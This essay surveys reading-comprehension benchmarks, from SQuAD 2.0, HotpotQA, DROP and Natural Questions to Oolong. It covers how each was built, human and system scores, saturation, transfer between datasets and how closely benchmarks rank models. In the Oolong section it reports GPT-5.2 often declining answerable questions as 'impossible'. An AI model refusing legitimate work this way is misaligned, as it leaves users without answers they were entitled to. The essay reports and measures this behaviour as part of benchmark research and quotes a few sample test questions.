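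Crowdworkers wrote 53,775 unanswerable questions for SQuAD 2.0. The best system tested scored 66.3 F1 on the SQuAD 2.0 test set, where people scored 89.5. The same architecture scored 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1. A program that never answered anything would score 48.9 on the new test set, so even 66.3 overstates the system's ability.

Unanswerable questions written by people were much harder for the system than ones generated automatically. It scored 67.6 on the development set of SQuAD 2.0, where people wrote the questions. It scored 89.6 when a program made unanswerable questions by swapping names, numbers and other words in existing ones, and 83.0 when a program paired questions with other paragraphs from the same article.

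According to *A BERT Baseline for the Natural Questions* (2019), systems based on BERT were only 2.5 points below the human score on SQuAD 2.0 by January 2019, about seven months after the dataset's paper came out. They passed the human score in March.

### Facts from two articles

Most SQuAD questions depend on a single sentence. For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) wanted questions that depend on two articles. They first gave crowdworkers arbitrary sets of paragraphs, but there was usually nothing sensible to ask about them together, so they paired articles using Wikipedia's links instead. If the opening paragraph of one article links to another, a question can start from the first and pass through the second. Workers saw both opening paragraphs, wrote a question that required both, and marked the sentences that supported the answer.

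One example is the question "Which team does the player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP play for?" One paragraph names Buddy Hield as the basketball tournament's most valuable player, and the other identifies him as a Sacramento Kings player.

Other questions compare two things from the same list, such as two rock bands. Yang and colleagues noticed that a question like "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" can be answered from just one of the two articles, so they included yes-or-no questions, such as whether the two bands come from the same country.

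HotpotQA's development and test sets also exclude easy questions. The researchers moved these to the training set: 18,089 from workers who had mostly written questions answerable from one paragraph, and 56,814 that the researchers' own system answered correctly and confidently.

Their system scored 59.0 F1 when it received the two right paragraphs and eight distractors, and 34.4 when it had to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. People scored 91.4 when one worker's answers were compared with those of at least three others. Distractors were not the main difficulty, since the system scored only 67.0 on the development questions, up from 58.3, when it received just the sentences that supported the answer.

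Yang and colleagues checked 100 questions and judged that six required only one paragraph and two had no answer. Min and colleagues found that only 27 of the 100 they checked required both paragraphs. Yang and colleagues classified the reasoning that a question describes, while Min and colleagues considered whether a reader with all ten paragraphs could answer it with less reasoning.

The best system on HotpotQA had reached 83.6 by September 2021, which Dzendzik and colleagues compare with a human score of 96.4. That human score matches the upper bound in the HotpotQA paper, which scores answers and supporting sentences together and uses the closest match among several workers. If the 83.6 counts answers alone, the fairer comparison is with the human score of 91.4 for answers only, and the gap was about 8 points instead of 13.

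### Arithmetic over a paragraph

By early 2019, systems had outscored people on SQuAD, and many new datasets added complications such as conversations or searches through many documents. Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) thought systems still did not understand single paragraphs, so for *DROP* they wanted questions that a system could answer only by finding several facts and then adding, counting or comparing them.

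Dua and colleagues built DROP from Wikipedia passages full of numbers, mainly summaries of American football games and history articles. Crowdworkers wrote at least 12 questions for each set of five passages. BiDAF tried to answer each question as they wrote, and they could submit only those it got wrong. Bartolo and colleagues later used a similar method with stronger models.

In one passage, Matt Prater kicks a field goal for Denver and John Kasay kicks three for Carolina, each mentioned separately. Asked "Which kicker kicked the most field goals?", BiDAF answered Matt Prater. To answer correctly, a reader has to find all the kicks, group them by player and count them.

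Two-thirds of the answers in the training set are numbers, so the researchers changed SQuAD's F1 rule: an answer scores zero if its number differs from the one in the answer key, however many other words match. Under this rule, the best existing system scored 32.7. Their own system, which could also count, add and subtract, scored 47.0, and expert readers scored 96.4.

DROP's filter excluded only questions that BiDAF could answer, and BiDAF was already out of date. Dua and colleagues chose it because it was easy to run on a server and still performed reasonably well. Even so, models took years to close most of the gap to human performance.

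### Questions that people typed into Google

Most of the other datasets used questions written to test a reader. NewsQA's crowdworkers asked about things they wanted to know, but they were hired to ask. In *Natural Questions*, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues instead used queries that people had entered into Google to find information for themselves. They took queries of at least eight words that several people had entered within a short time, and kept those with a Wikipedia page among the first five results. An annotator then read the page and marked a long answer, usually a paragraph, and a short one where possible. Annotators found no answer on the page for about half of the questions. These questions came from ordinary searches, whereas the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 were written to be impossible.

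One query is "can you make and receive calls in airplane mode". The Wikipedia paragraph explains that the setting stops a device's radio transmissions, so the reader has to work out that the answer is no.

Real questions often have several acceptable answers or none that everyone accepts. For "when are hops added to the brewing process", 13 of 25 annotators found a paragraph that answered the question, but at most four chose the one Kwiatkowski and colleagues show as their example. To estimate the best possible score, they collected 25 annotations for each of 302 questions. They pooled 20 of these into one answer per question and scored it against the other five.

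| Natural Questions, F1 | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Best system in the original paper | 55.0 | 35.1 |
| One annotator | 73.4 | 57.5 |
| Pooled annotators | 87.2 | 75.7 |
| RikiNet, single model | 74.3 | 57.9 |
| RikiNet, several models combined | 76.1 | 61.3 |

The last two rows come from *RikiNet* (2020). Its single model scored slightly higher than the single annotator about a year after the dataset came out, but the margins mean little because the human scores rest on only 302 questions. Kwiatkowski and colleagues had expected a good system to pass one annotator, since it can learn which answer most annotators would choose. The combined RikiNet models scored 11 to 14 points below the pooled annotators, which is better evidence that systems could still improve.

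### What became of the six

| Dataset | First system | People | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsQA (2016) | 50.0 | 69.4 | Among the hardest benchmarks in a 2021 comparison |
| RACE (2017) | 44.1 | 73.3 | About 93 by 2023 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (2018) | 66.3 | 89.5 | Passed people in March 2019 |
| HotpotQA (2018) | 59.0 | 91.4 | 83.6 by September 2021 |
| DROP (2019) | 47.0 | 96.4 | 90.2 by mid-2025 |
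| Natural Questions (2019), short answers | 35.1 | 57.5 | 61.3 by April 2020 |

The scores are F1 except on RACE, where they are accuracy. The first system for DROP is the researchers' own.

SQuAD 2.0 had one of the smaller gaps between systems and people at release, while DROP had the largest and took far longer to approach the human level. Six datasets are too few to establish that larger gaps take longer to close. The date on which systems "passed people" also depends on which human score is used. If Kwiatkowski and colleagues had reported only the pooled human score, nobody would have described Natural Questions as beaten in 2020.

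### DROP and SQuAD in 2026

OpenAI published DROP results for its models in *simple-evals*, a collection of test code and scores that it stopped updating for new models in July 2025. DROP was the only test in its table in which a model reads a passage and answers questions about it. SQuAD was not there at all. A footnote describes DROP as saturated for OpenAI's newer models. Here are some of the scores, beside those on GPQA, the graduate-level science test:

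| Model | DROP, F1 | GPQA, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 86.0 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 82.2 | 50.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.4 | 66.3 |
| o3, default setting | 80.6 | 82.8 |
| o3, high reasoning effort | 89.8 | 83.4 |
| o1 | 90.2 | 75.7 |

The dataset probably isn't saturated by the stricter definition, since the models' scores span almost 11 points and the best is six points below the expert readers. But the order of the scores makes little sense as a ranking of reading ability, because the smallest GPT-4.1 model beats the largest and o3 gains nine points just from a change of setting.

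Arithmetic is unlikely to explain the missing points, since o1 got 96.4% on MATH-500. Some of the errors may come from the answer key, in which Vendrow and colleagues found mistakes, or from the scoring program, which rejects some correct answers because of their form. Whatever the cause, DROP was no longer much use for telling OpenAI's models apart.

The old datasets are still used in research on other subjects. *Intra-Prompt Parallel Decoding for Common-Context Question Answering* (2026), on producing answers faster, includes results on RACE and the public development set of SQuAD 2.0. *Beyond Position Bias* (2026), on shortening the text a model has to process, uses SQuAD, NewsQA, DROP and RACE. A nearly saturated test is good enough for this work because the researchers want to know whether a model loses accuracy when it runs faster or sees less text, and a drop from a high score is easy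 to notice.

### Gathering facts across long texts

Newer reading tests use much longer texts. Many hide one relevant passage in a large amount of irrelevant text, which mainly tests searching. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) was designed for questions that depend on many parts of a text but have answers short enough to mark automatically.

Half of Oolong is synthetic. The researchers took short texts from existing classification datasets, such as messages to label by topic or sentiment, and gave each a date and a user number. They joined these into inputs of 1,000 to 4 million tokens, the word pieces that a language model processes. A question might be which label is most common, or whether a label became more frequent after a certain date. The model has to label the texts itself and then count. For numerical answers, the score is multiplied by 0.75 for each unit of error,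 so a count that is off by two earns about 56 points out of 100.

DROP kept only questions that a model got wrong, whereas Bertsch and colleagues removed every short text that two fairly modest models both mislabelled. They did this because one incorrect label could make the answers to many questions wrong, and they wanted all the difficulty to come from combining easy steps.

The other half uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which people play Dungeons & Dragons for four or five hours an episode. Fans had logged the dice rolls and spells by hand, which gave the researchers an answer key. One question is how many cantrips (simple spells) the players cast. Inputs range from one episode, at about 55,000 tokens, to 24 episodes.

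At 128,000 tokens, most models scored below 50%. Averaged over input lengths, Gemini 3 Pro's scores were 78.7 on the synthetic half and 57.9 on the transcripts, and GPT-5's were 70.8 and 47.0. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores do not show the current limit.

To find where the errors came from, Bertsch and colleagues also put the correct label beside each short text in the synthetic half. Scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, so most of the difficulty was in finding and combining the right items. On the transcripts, GPT-5 scored 16 to 18 points lower with a search tool and the ability to run code than when it read them directly.

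Some of the failures had little to do with reading. On synthetic inputs of 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro ran out of tokens while reasoning and returned no answer 45% of the time. GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-5 because it often declined to try, calling the task impossible. It attempted 32% of the questions and got 52.8% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% right. Overall, GPT-5.2 answered about 17% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 about 37%. Models earned credit on SQuAD 2.0 for declining to answer when the text had no answer, but every Oolong question has an answer.

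The researchers accept that a program could solve the synthetic half by having a model label one text at a time and then adding up the results, but they argue that people usually give a model a long document and ask about it directly. That reasonably supports using the test to measure how well a model handles a long input in one go, but it is less convincing if users increasingly rely on agents that break a job into parts. The transcripts are harder to split up, because players discuss the same spell over many turns and sometimes revise an event afterwards.

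Other tests cover whole books. Bertsch and colleagues mention one on out-of-copyright novels, with tasks about where characters are and how much time has passed. The recent collection LongBench v2 includes questions whose answers depend on distant parts of a document.

### Answering from the text

A model given a long text may ignore it and answer from what it learned in training, especially if the text is a famous book or other widely discussed material. Guo, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Facts*, tried to avoid this with Text2DistBench, a test built from YouTube comments on films and songs released at least six months after the end of the model's training data.

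A model reads 50 comments and then, for example, estimates what share are positive or identifies which aspect of a film people mention most. An estimate starts at 100 points and loses half the total difference between its percentages and the true ones. If 60% are positive and 40% negative, an answer of 70% and 30% is wrong by 10 points on each, so it scores 90.

All six models tested, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did much better than random guessing. Questions about one property were easiest, and questions about combinations, such as how many comments praise the acting, were hardest. GPT-5.1 was best at estimating percentages, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was best at naming the second most common category.

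But the models could often estimate the percentages well from the film's description alone, because new films resemble old ones and viewers' reactions are fairly predictable. Using recent material keeps a model from remembering the comments, but it can still guess what they probably were. A fair reading of the scores would subtract what a model gets without the comments, much as Kaushik and Lipton did when they hid SQuAD's passages.

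### Mastered skills and faulty tests

NewsQA, RACE and SQuAD 2.0 all appeared before a system passed the leaderboard's human F1 on SQuAD 1.1 in September 2018. Researchers built them because they thought earlier tests covered too little, not because systems had mastered those tests. The later DROP and Natural Questions papers did point to systems matching or beating people, but they also argued that the earlier tests had overstated what those systems could do.

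High scores on SQuAD 2.0 seem to reflect a faulty test more than a mastered skill. Kwiatkowski and colleagues argued that a system could, with little reasoning, recognise questions written to be unanswerable. Results on their own dataset, Natural Questions, fit that view. In January 2019, when BERT systems were within 2.5 points of people on SQuAD 2.0, *A BERT Baseline for the Natural Questions* reported a system 22.5 points below the pooled annotators on long answers and 23 below on short ones. The comparison is imperfect because Natural Questions also uses whole Wikipedia pages and a stricter human score. HotpotQA had a clearer fault, since many of its questions did not require the two steps they described.

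RACE is the dataset that systems have most plausibly mastered. Teachers wrote it to measure reading, only about 5% of its questions were faulty, and systems came close to the highest score those questions allow. But its questions and answers were on public websites before Lai and colleagues collected them, so language models trained on web text may have seen some of them.

Systems have probably mastered the arithmetic in DROP, but not gathering scattered facts. The kicker question involves four field goals in one passage, while Oolong requires the same steps over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The models that Bertsch and colleagues tested got steadily worse as the text grew. This challenge has lasted because researchers can make it harder by lengthening the text, whereas a trick in how people write questions works only until a system learns to recognise it.

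### The case against constant replacement

Every new dataset takes money and time. Dua and colleagues spent $60,000 on crowdworkers for DROP's 96,567 questions, or about 62 cents per question. Natural Questions annotators took 80 seconds per example on average. With one annotation for each of the 307,373 training questions and five for each of the 15,672 development and test questions, that comes to roughly 8,600 hours of work, or more than four full-time weeks for each of about 50 people. These figures exclude the researchers' time.

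Reading-comprehension datasets can also be built more cheaply. Lai and colleagues used exam questions that teachers had already written. Guo and colleagues can refresh Text2DistBench without human annotators, because several language models label the comments and vote. People who checked the labels found 95% of them correct. The remaining errors matter more as scores rise, and a model may have an advantage if it makes the same mistakes as the models that produced the labels. The released version is also small, with 20 films and songs and 540 questions. Each of its three tasks has only 20 questions on combinations, so one answer changes the score on those questions by up to five points.

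A new dataset also makes progress harder to track, because scores on it aren't directly comparable with scores on older ones. The human score is 69.4 on NewsQA and 96.4 on DROP, but this doesn't mean news stories are harder to understand than football reports. The NewsQA readers had to match a phrase in a long article, while DROP's experts mostly gave numbers. Even SQuAD 2.0, which added new questions to the old ones, has a different set of test articles. It dropped those that had no unanswerable questions, leaving 28 of the original 46. A system's scores on the two versions therefore differ partly because the articles differ.

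Reusing an old dataset does not guarantee comparable results either. *KGCaRe* (2026), on answering complex questions with automatically built networks of facts, reports results on 500 of HotpotQA's 7,405 development questions. For a system that scores around 70%, the standard error is about two points on a sample of that size and half a point on the full set. Running the full set takes more computation, but a small improvement over an older result could easily be luck when measured on only 500 questions.

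Many new datasets also attract few users, as the sparse records in Ott and colleagues' collection show. Such a dataset can still look difficult because hardly anyone has tried to improve on its results. The 44-point gap between people and the best system on RecipeQA may reflect a real weakness in systems or just a lack of attempts, and it is impossible to tell which from the leaderboard alone.

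## Do several datasets prevent overfitting to one?

Researchers build new reading-comprehension datasets partly to keep the field from depending on a single one. Having several could guard against two of the problems called overfitting. A trained system may work only on the dataset it was trained on, and a method, such as a network design, may beat its rivals on only one dataset.

### Systems trained on one dataset

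Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, trained five copies of BERT, each on a different dataset, and tested every copy on all five. Two of the datasets need introducing. TriviaQA pairs questions from trivia websites with documents that its makers found afterwards, and QuAC's questions come from a conversation about a Wikipedia article. The scores are F1:

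| Trained on | SQuAD 2.0 | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | QuAC | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 46.7 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 41.1 |
| TriviaQA | 49.8 | 58.7 | 42.1 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| Natural Questions | 53.5 | 46.3 | 73.5 | 21.6 | 24.7 |
| QuAC | 39.4 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 13.8 |
| NewsQA | 52.1 | 38.4 | 41.7 | 20.4 | 60.1 |

On each dataset's test, the copy trained on that dataset scored 12 to 25 points higher than the next best. The other copies' scores on SQuAD 2.0, between 49.8 and 53.5, are little evidence that they can answer its questions, because a program that never answers gets about half marks.

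Some of the losses have nothing to do with reading. QuAC's answers average 14 words, while the other datasets' answers average two to four, so a system that has learned to give short answers loses points on QuAC even when it finds the right sentence. Miller and colleagues noted more generally that such datasets differ in their texts, question writers and collection methods at the same time, which makes a drop in score from one to another hard to interpret.

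In *MultiQA*, Talmor and Berant (2019) changed only the text, pairing TriviaQA's questions once with Wikipedia pages and once with snippets from Google searches. On the snippets, a BERT system trained on snippets got 60.7% of the answers exactly right, and one trained on the Wikipedia pages got 48.4%. The 12-point difference came from the text.

They also ran a wider comparison over ten datasets. Even with the most helpful other dataset for training, exact-match scores were 31.5% lower on average than after training on the target dataset itself. For example, a BERT system trained on SQuAD scored 31.8 on NewsQA, while one trained on NewsQA scored 46.0. Systems built on BERT transferred 21% better on average than older ones, but the advantage was much smaller on web snippets than on Wikipedia text, which was part of BERT's training data.

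### Training on several datasets

The obvious remedy is to train one system on several datasets. Talmor and Berant first did this without adding any data, taking 15,000 questions from each of five datasets instead of 75,000 from one. On datasets not used in training, the system trained on the mixture scored 3.7% below the one trained on the best single dataset. That is a good result because nobody knows in advance which single dataset will be best.

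Increasing the training mixture from about 37,000 questions to 375,000 also raised scores on unseen datasets, by 26% on average. But on DROP, the largest mixture gave only 11.3% exact match, while DROP's own 33,573 usable questions gave 17.9%. The mixture had eleven times as many questions, but they were of other kinds.

Talmor and Berant's final system, a larger BERT trained on all 375,000 questions, beat the same model trained on a single dataset in every comparison they report. It was also more accurate on SQuAD paragraphs to which Jia and Liang had added misleading sentences, scoring 73.1 F1 against 66.3. Talmor and Berant wrote that it surpassed people on NewsQA, which is true of exact match (52.3 against 46.5) but not of F1 (67.4 against 69.4).

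A competition in the same year tested the idea with more teams. In *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019) converted 18 datasets to SQuAD's span format. Ten teams trained systems on six of the datasets, and the organisers tested these systems on the other twelve. They had released sample questions from six of those twelve and kept the names of the other six secret.

| System | Six training datasets | Six known test datasets | Six secret test datasets | All twelve |
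|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner (Baidu) | 84.1 | 68.9 | 76.1 | 72.5 |
| Organisers' BERT-Large | 76.3 | 57.4 | 66.1 | 61.8 |
| Lowest entry | 71.1 | 50.5 | 61.7 | 56.1 |

If the winners had tuned their system to the sample questions, its lead over the organisers' system should have shrunk on the secret datasets. The lead fell only from 11.5 points on the known datasets to 10.0 on the secret ones, so tuning can explain little of it.

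The systems also ranked in nearly the same order on familiar and unfamiliar datasets. The main results of Fisch and colleagues cover eleven systems, those of nine of the ten teams and two baselines of their own. Only three of the 55 pairs of systems changed places between the six familiar datasets and the twelve unfamiliar ones. Performance on familiar data was therefore an excellent predictor of which system would do best elsewhere, but a poor predictor of its score.

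The organisers then gave their BERT system a small amount of training on each of the six known test datasets. This narrowed the winner's lead on all of them but closed it on only one, a set of questions generated from templates. Training on the right kind of question therefore explains only part of the winner's advantage.

Using several datasets also helps because each has its own weaknesses, as Sen and Saffari's other experiments show. When they shuffled the sentences in every test passage, the score on SQuAD fell only from 75.6 to 70.5, but on TriviaQA it fell from 58.7 to 38.7, so sentence order mattered much more in TriviaQA. When they replaced 90% of the training answers with random phrases, the SQuAD system still scored 32.1 on answerable questions, compared with 78.5 after normal training, while the TriviaQA system scored zero. A third of SQuAD's answerable questions may be so easy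 that a system can learn to answer them from few correct examples.

### Concurrence between benchmarks

A method whose systems transfer badly may still be the best one, so this evidence doesn't settle whether researchers have been choosing the right methods. Liu, Lee and colleagues tested this directly in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (2021, final version 2023). They trained and tested 20 methods from 2016 to 2020 on each of 32 benchmarks separately. They use "concurrence" to mean how similarly two benchmarks rank the methods.

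Their main measure is Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which compares the methods two at a time:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

It is 1 when the two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The exact-match scores of four of their methods show how it works. BiDAF and FusionNet are neural networks trained mainly on the dataset itself. BERT-Base and SpanBERT-Large build on language models already trained on large amounts of ordinary text.

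| Method | SQuAD | Rank | DROP | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT-Large | 88.74 | 1 | 75.05 | 1 |
| BERT-Base | 81.46 | 2 | 52.63 | 3 |
| FusionNet | 72.90 | 3 | 57.82 | 2 |
| BiDAF | 67.39 | 4 | 51.36 | 4 |

Four methods make six pairs. Five are in the same order on both datasets, and one, BERT-Base and FusionNet, is reversed, so τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. τ does not depend on the size of the gaps. BERT-Base leads FusionNet by almost nine points on SQuAD and trails it by five on DROP, but the reversal would count the same if the margins were a tenth of a point.

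The 20 methods form 190 pairs. The comparison is between SQuAD and five datasets with human-written questions. In QAMR, the only new dataset here, crowdworkers wrote questions about single sentences.

| Benchmark | Concurrence with SQuAD (τ) | Pairs in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| QAMR | 0.94 | 6 of 190 |
| HotpotQA | 0.92 | 8 |
| NewsQA | 0.87 | 12 |
| Natural Questions | 0.84 | 15 |
| DROP | 0.77 | 22 |

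Liu and colleagues treat anything above 0.8 as high. The largest version of a model called ALBERT came first on SQuAD and on all of the other five datasets. For these 20 methods, years of work on the SQuAD leaderboard did not produce designs that worked only on SQuAD.

DocumentReader is a small exception that shows what such overfitting would look like. Its published code replaced every word missing from a fixed vocabulary with a single marker for "unknown". This did no harm on SQuAD, where few words are missing. On the CNN dataset, where names had been replaced with numbered markers, it made most of the possible answers look identical. Even after Liu and colleagues fixed this, the two versions of DocumentReader came last of the 20 methods on CNN, although two other methods had scored below both of them on SQuAD. The researchers suspect that the same focus on SQuAD may have influenced the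 network's design.

### Where the rankings came apart

ReCoRD, a fill-in-the-blank dataset built from news stories, has a concurrence of 0.79 with SQuAD, which is close to the threshold for high agreement. In the published scores, τ between the two datasets is 0.82 for the ten methods built on pre-trained language models but only 0.29 for the ten older methods. The overall figure is still high because it also counts pairs of one newer and one older method, and the newer method wins all of those on both datasets. Among the older methods, FusionNet beats a simpler network called RaSoR by eight points on SQuAD but loses to it by two on ReCoRD.

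Liu and colleagues trace this to ReCoRD's makers removing every question that SAN, a strong system of the time, answered correctly. On SQuAD, SAN scored above all ten older methods and below all ten newer ones. The filter removed many questions that the better older methods could have answered, leaving all ten with scores between 29 and 39, in an order that meant little. The newer methods could answer much of what SAN could not, so the remaining questions still separated them. A dataset filtered against one model can therefore rank stronger systems sensibly but weaker ones almost at random.

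The rankings agreed least on bAbI, a set of artificial tasks written in template sentences. On the first task, 18 of the 20 methods scored 100%. The exceptions were the two versions of SpanBERT, the larger of which was second best on SQuAD but got 61% here. The low agreement is weak evidence of a neglected reading skill, because a task on which nearly every method scores 100% does little to rank them. The two SpanBERT versions still scored only about 57% when trained on 9,000 examples instead of 900, so a lack of training data does not explain their low scores.

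High agreement needs the same caution, because two benchmarks can rank methods alike without requiring the same reading skills. Liu and colleagues built a dataset with no real sentences in it. Each passage is a string of facts from the database Wikidata, such as "Mae Jemison profession astronaut", and each question is one fact, reworded, with a piece missing. By the published scores, the dataset's concurrence with SQuAD is about 0.86, higher than that of Natural Questions or DROP. The rankings can agree as long as the methods that do better on one benchmark are also better at something the other needs, in this case connecting different wordings of the same fact.

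When Liu and colleagues kept only 20,000 of SQuAD's 87,599 training questions, the ranking of the methods hardly changed (τ = 0.94). With 1,000 questions, τ fell to 0.77, the same as the concurrence between SQuAD and DROP. A dataset meant only for comparing methods could therefore be much cheaper to build than SQuAD, as long as its test set stays large.

### What the high agreement leaves open

Because of how the study's methods and datasets came to be included, it does not support the conclusion that NewsQA, HotpotQA and DROP added little, even though SQuAD would have given nearly the same ranking.

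All 20 methods first proved effective on SQuAD. They are therefore a suitable sample for testing whether SQuAD's popularity produced methods that fail elsewhere, but not whether other datasets would have led researchers to different methods. A design that helped on DROP but not on SQuAD was unlikely to be among the 20.

Liu and colleagues used the version of DROP from the 2019 competition, which keeps only questions whose answer is a span of the passage. By Talmor and Berant's count, that is 33,573 of about 96,000 questions. The missing two-thirds, roughly, include the questions whose answer a system has to calculate. Some of the remaining questions still require reasoning, such as "Which team allowed the most first half points?" But the system that Dua and colleagues built for DROP, which beat the best existing one on the full dataset, could also do arithmetic, which would be useless on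 the span version and nearly useless on SQuAD. Liu and colleagues therefore left out the part of DROP that was most unlike SQuAD, along with the kind of method that part was designed to encourage.

The mix of methods also raises the agreement. Ten are built on pre-trained language models and ten are not, and nearly any dataset will rank the first group above the second. Of the 190 pairs of methods, 100 contain one from each group. Among the ten older methods, which don't use pre-trained models, τ between SQuAD and DROP is only 0.56.

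Some of the reversals may be due to chance. The DROP scores are consistent with a test of about 1,500 questions, for which the standard error is around 1.3 points. Nine of the ten pairs of older methods that change order are less than a point apart on DROP, so a second sample of questions might well restore their original order. Chance cannot explain the results for BERT-Base, which beat all ten older methods on SQuAD by at least eight points but lost to eight of them on DROP by two to five points. These losses account for eight of the 22 reversals.

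Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other methods or benchmarks might have given different results. They also tried only the SQuAD training settings and five random alternatives for each method, because tuning every method for every dataset would have cost too much. The study stops in 2020, before researchers began to test language models on benchmarks without training them on each one.

### Averages over many tests

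Another way to guard against overfitting to a single dataset is to average results over many. GLUE, released in 2018, averages a system's results on nine language tasks. Systems passed its human score in about a year. SuperGLUE followed in 2019 with harder tasks, and systems passed its human score in January 2021. Averaging over many tasks did not make either benchmark last longer than SQuAD had.

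Averaging scores over several datasets protects against a method that is good at only one task, since a gain of nine points on a single GLUE task raises the average by just one. But GLUE gives every task the same weight, although WNLI has fewer than 150 test questions and QQP has almost 391,000. One more correct answer on WNLI raises the average about as much as 2,700 more on QQP, so a few lucky answers on WNLI can decide a close ranking.

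An average also hides how models compare on each dataset, and that comparison is why the extra datasets are useful. Over SQuAD and the five other human-written datasets in the study by Liu and colleagues, BERT-Base averages 63.0 and FusionNet 59.4, but FusionNet scores five points higher than BERT-Base on DROP.

The result also depends on which datasets are included. According to *Position* (2026), Dehghani and colleagues named this the "benchmark lottery" in 2021, because a different choice of tasks can produce a different winner. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) measured the effect by drawing differently composed samples from one large pool of questions. A model's accuracy varied across samples by an average of 3.4 points in English and 5.0 in Korean. In more than half of the comparisons between two ways of sampling, a model's typical rank differed by more than chance would explain, although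 the broad order of the leaderboard held.

### How closely current models' scores agree

Language models are now tested on dozens of benchmarks each, so the overlap between benchmarks can be measured. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed the 96 model versions that had scores on all twelve main benchmarks of a leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. Four of the twelve imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools, and the others test areas such as academic knowledge and scientific programming.

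Scores were positively correlated on every pair of benchmarks. The average Spearman rank correlation was 0.79, but Spearman's measure usually gives higher values than Kendall's τ. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, 0.79 corresponds to a τ of about 0.6, which means two benchmarks rank about one in five pairs of models in opposite orders. For SQuAD and DROP, the order differed for about one pair in nine, and for SQuAD and QAMR, one in 32.

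Current benchmarks may agree less partly because models no longer train on each benchmark before being tested on it. Liu and colleagues gave all 20 methods the same training on every dataset, whereas current models have had whatever practice their developers happened to provide. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), models ranked differently on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA, when tested directly. The two rankings were much more alike after each model had practised on the type of problem. Some of what a new benchmark seems to add may therefore reflect which models have seen similar questions before.

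The agreement that remains comes largely from progress over time. Zhu found that a single underlying score explained 74.5% of the variation that the twelve benchmarks shared, and that this score closely followed the models' release dates. Adjusting every benchmark for release date lowered the share to 59.6%, but with 96 models, this drop could be due to chance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) similarly analyzed a leaderboard of open models. According to Zhu, the common score there followed model size, and adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48.

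Mixing old and new methods had the same effect on concurrence. Almost any test will rank a 2026 model above a 2023 one. People choosing a model usually compare several that came out within a few months of each other, and benchmarks agree less on those than the overall figure suggests. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites work by Perlitz and colleagues showing that measured agreement depends on how many models are compared, which ones, and whether one looks at the whole ranking or only the top.

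The ability a benchmark is supposed to measure is a poor guide to whether it will rank models the same way as another benchmark. Desai and colleagues grouped benchmarks by ability and found that rankings on reasoning benchmarks matched rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as well as they matched one another. Only summarisation benchmarks ranked models distinctly. In a regression that included both format and ability, sharing a format, meaning the way answers are collected and scored, predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing an ability did. A new reading dataset with the same kind of answer as an old one is therefore likely to rank models similarly, even if its questions are about something else.

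Safety benchmarks, by contrast, often ranked models in quite different orders even when they were supposed to measure the same thing, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests. Desai and colleagues do not take this as proof that the benchmarks are bad, since a word like "bias" may cover several separate behaviours. But when they scored BBQ, a popular bias test, by accuracy, it agreed better with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. BBQ's questions describe an ambiguous situation, and the right answer is often that the text does not give enough information. A model can get these questions wrong through prejudice or careless reading.

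### Choosing which scores to publish

Having many benchmarks also gives developers more results to choose from when they publish. Suppose two equally good models are tested on twenty benchmarks, and chance decides the small differences between their scores. Each will score higher on about ten, and a developer who publishes only those ten will seem to have the better model. A fixed collection like GLUE prevents this because developers have to report results on every task.

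Developers can also choose which models to report, rather than which tests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site let a few companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the Arena's scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of direct comparisons. Some of that gain could be real if the versions differ in quality, but the paper reports an advantage even when they are identical.

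It is less clear that such choices distort the overall picture. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put many benchmarks on a common scale and estimated models' abilities separately from nine benchmarks that developers probably optimise for and ten that they probably do not. The difference between the two sets of estimates was not statistically significant. With only 19 benchmarks, though, the comparison could easily have missed a modest advantage from optimisation, and the leading models often differ by only a modest amount.

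### When a new dataset adds information

Reading-comprehension evidence suggests that a new dataset will mostly repeat an old ranking if its answers take the same form, researchers train every method on it, and the methods vary widely in quality. It can still be worth building for other reasons. On Amazon reviews, Miller and colleagues found systems in nearly the same order as on SQuAD, but they scored 17 points lower on average. SQuAD would have been enough for choosing between two systems, but not for a shop deciding whether any system could answer its customers' questions well enough.

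A new dataset is more likely to change the ranking of systems when it requires something that older tests did not, such as the calculated answers in DROP. Once an old test is saturated, a new dataset adds information whatever it measures, because the old test no longer ranks the top systems reliably.

Zhu proposes two tests that the makers of a benchmark can run with published scores:

1. Adjust all the benchmarks for the models' release dates, then check whether the new one still varies in a way that the others do not share.
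2. Hide the new benchmark's scores and try to predict them from the others, once with a single overall average and once with several separate underlying scores. If the second prediction is better, the benchmarks measure more than general ability.

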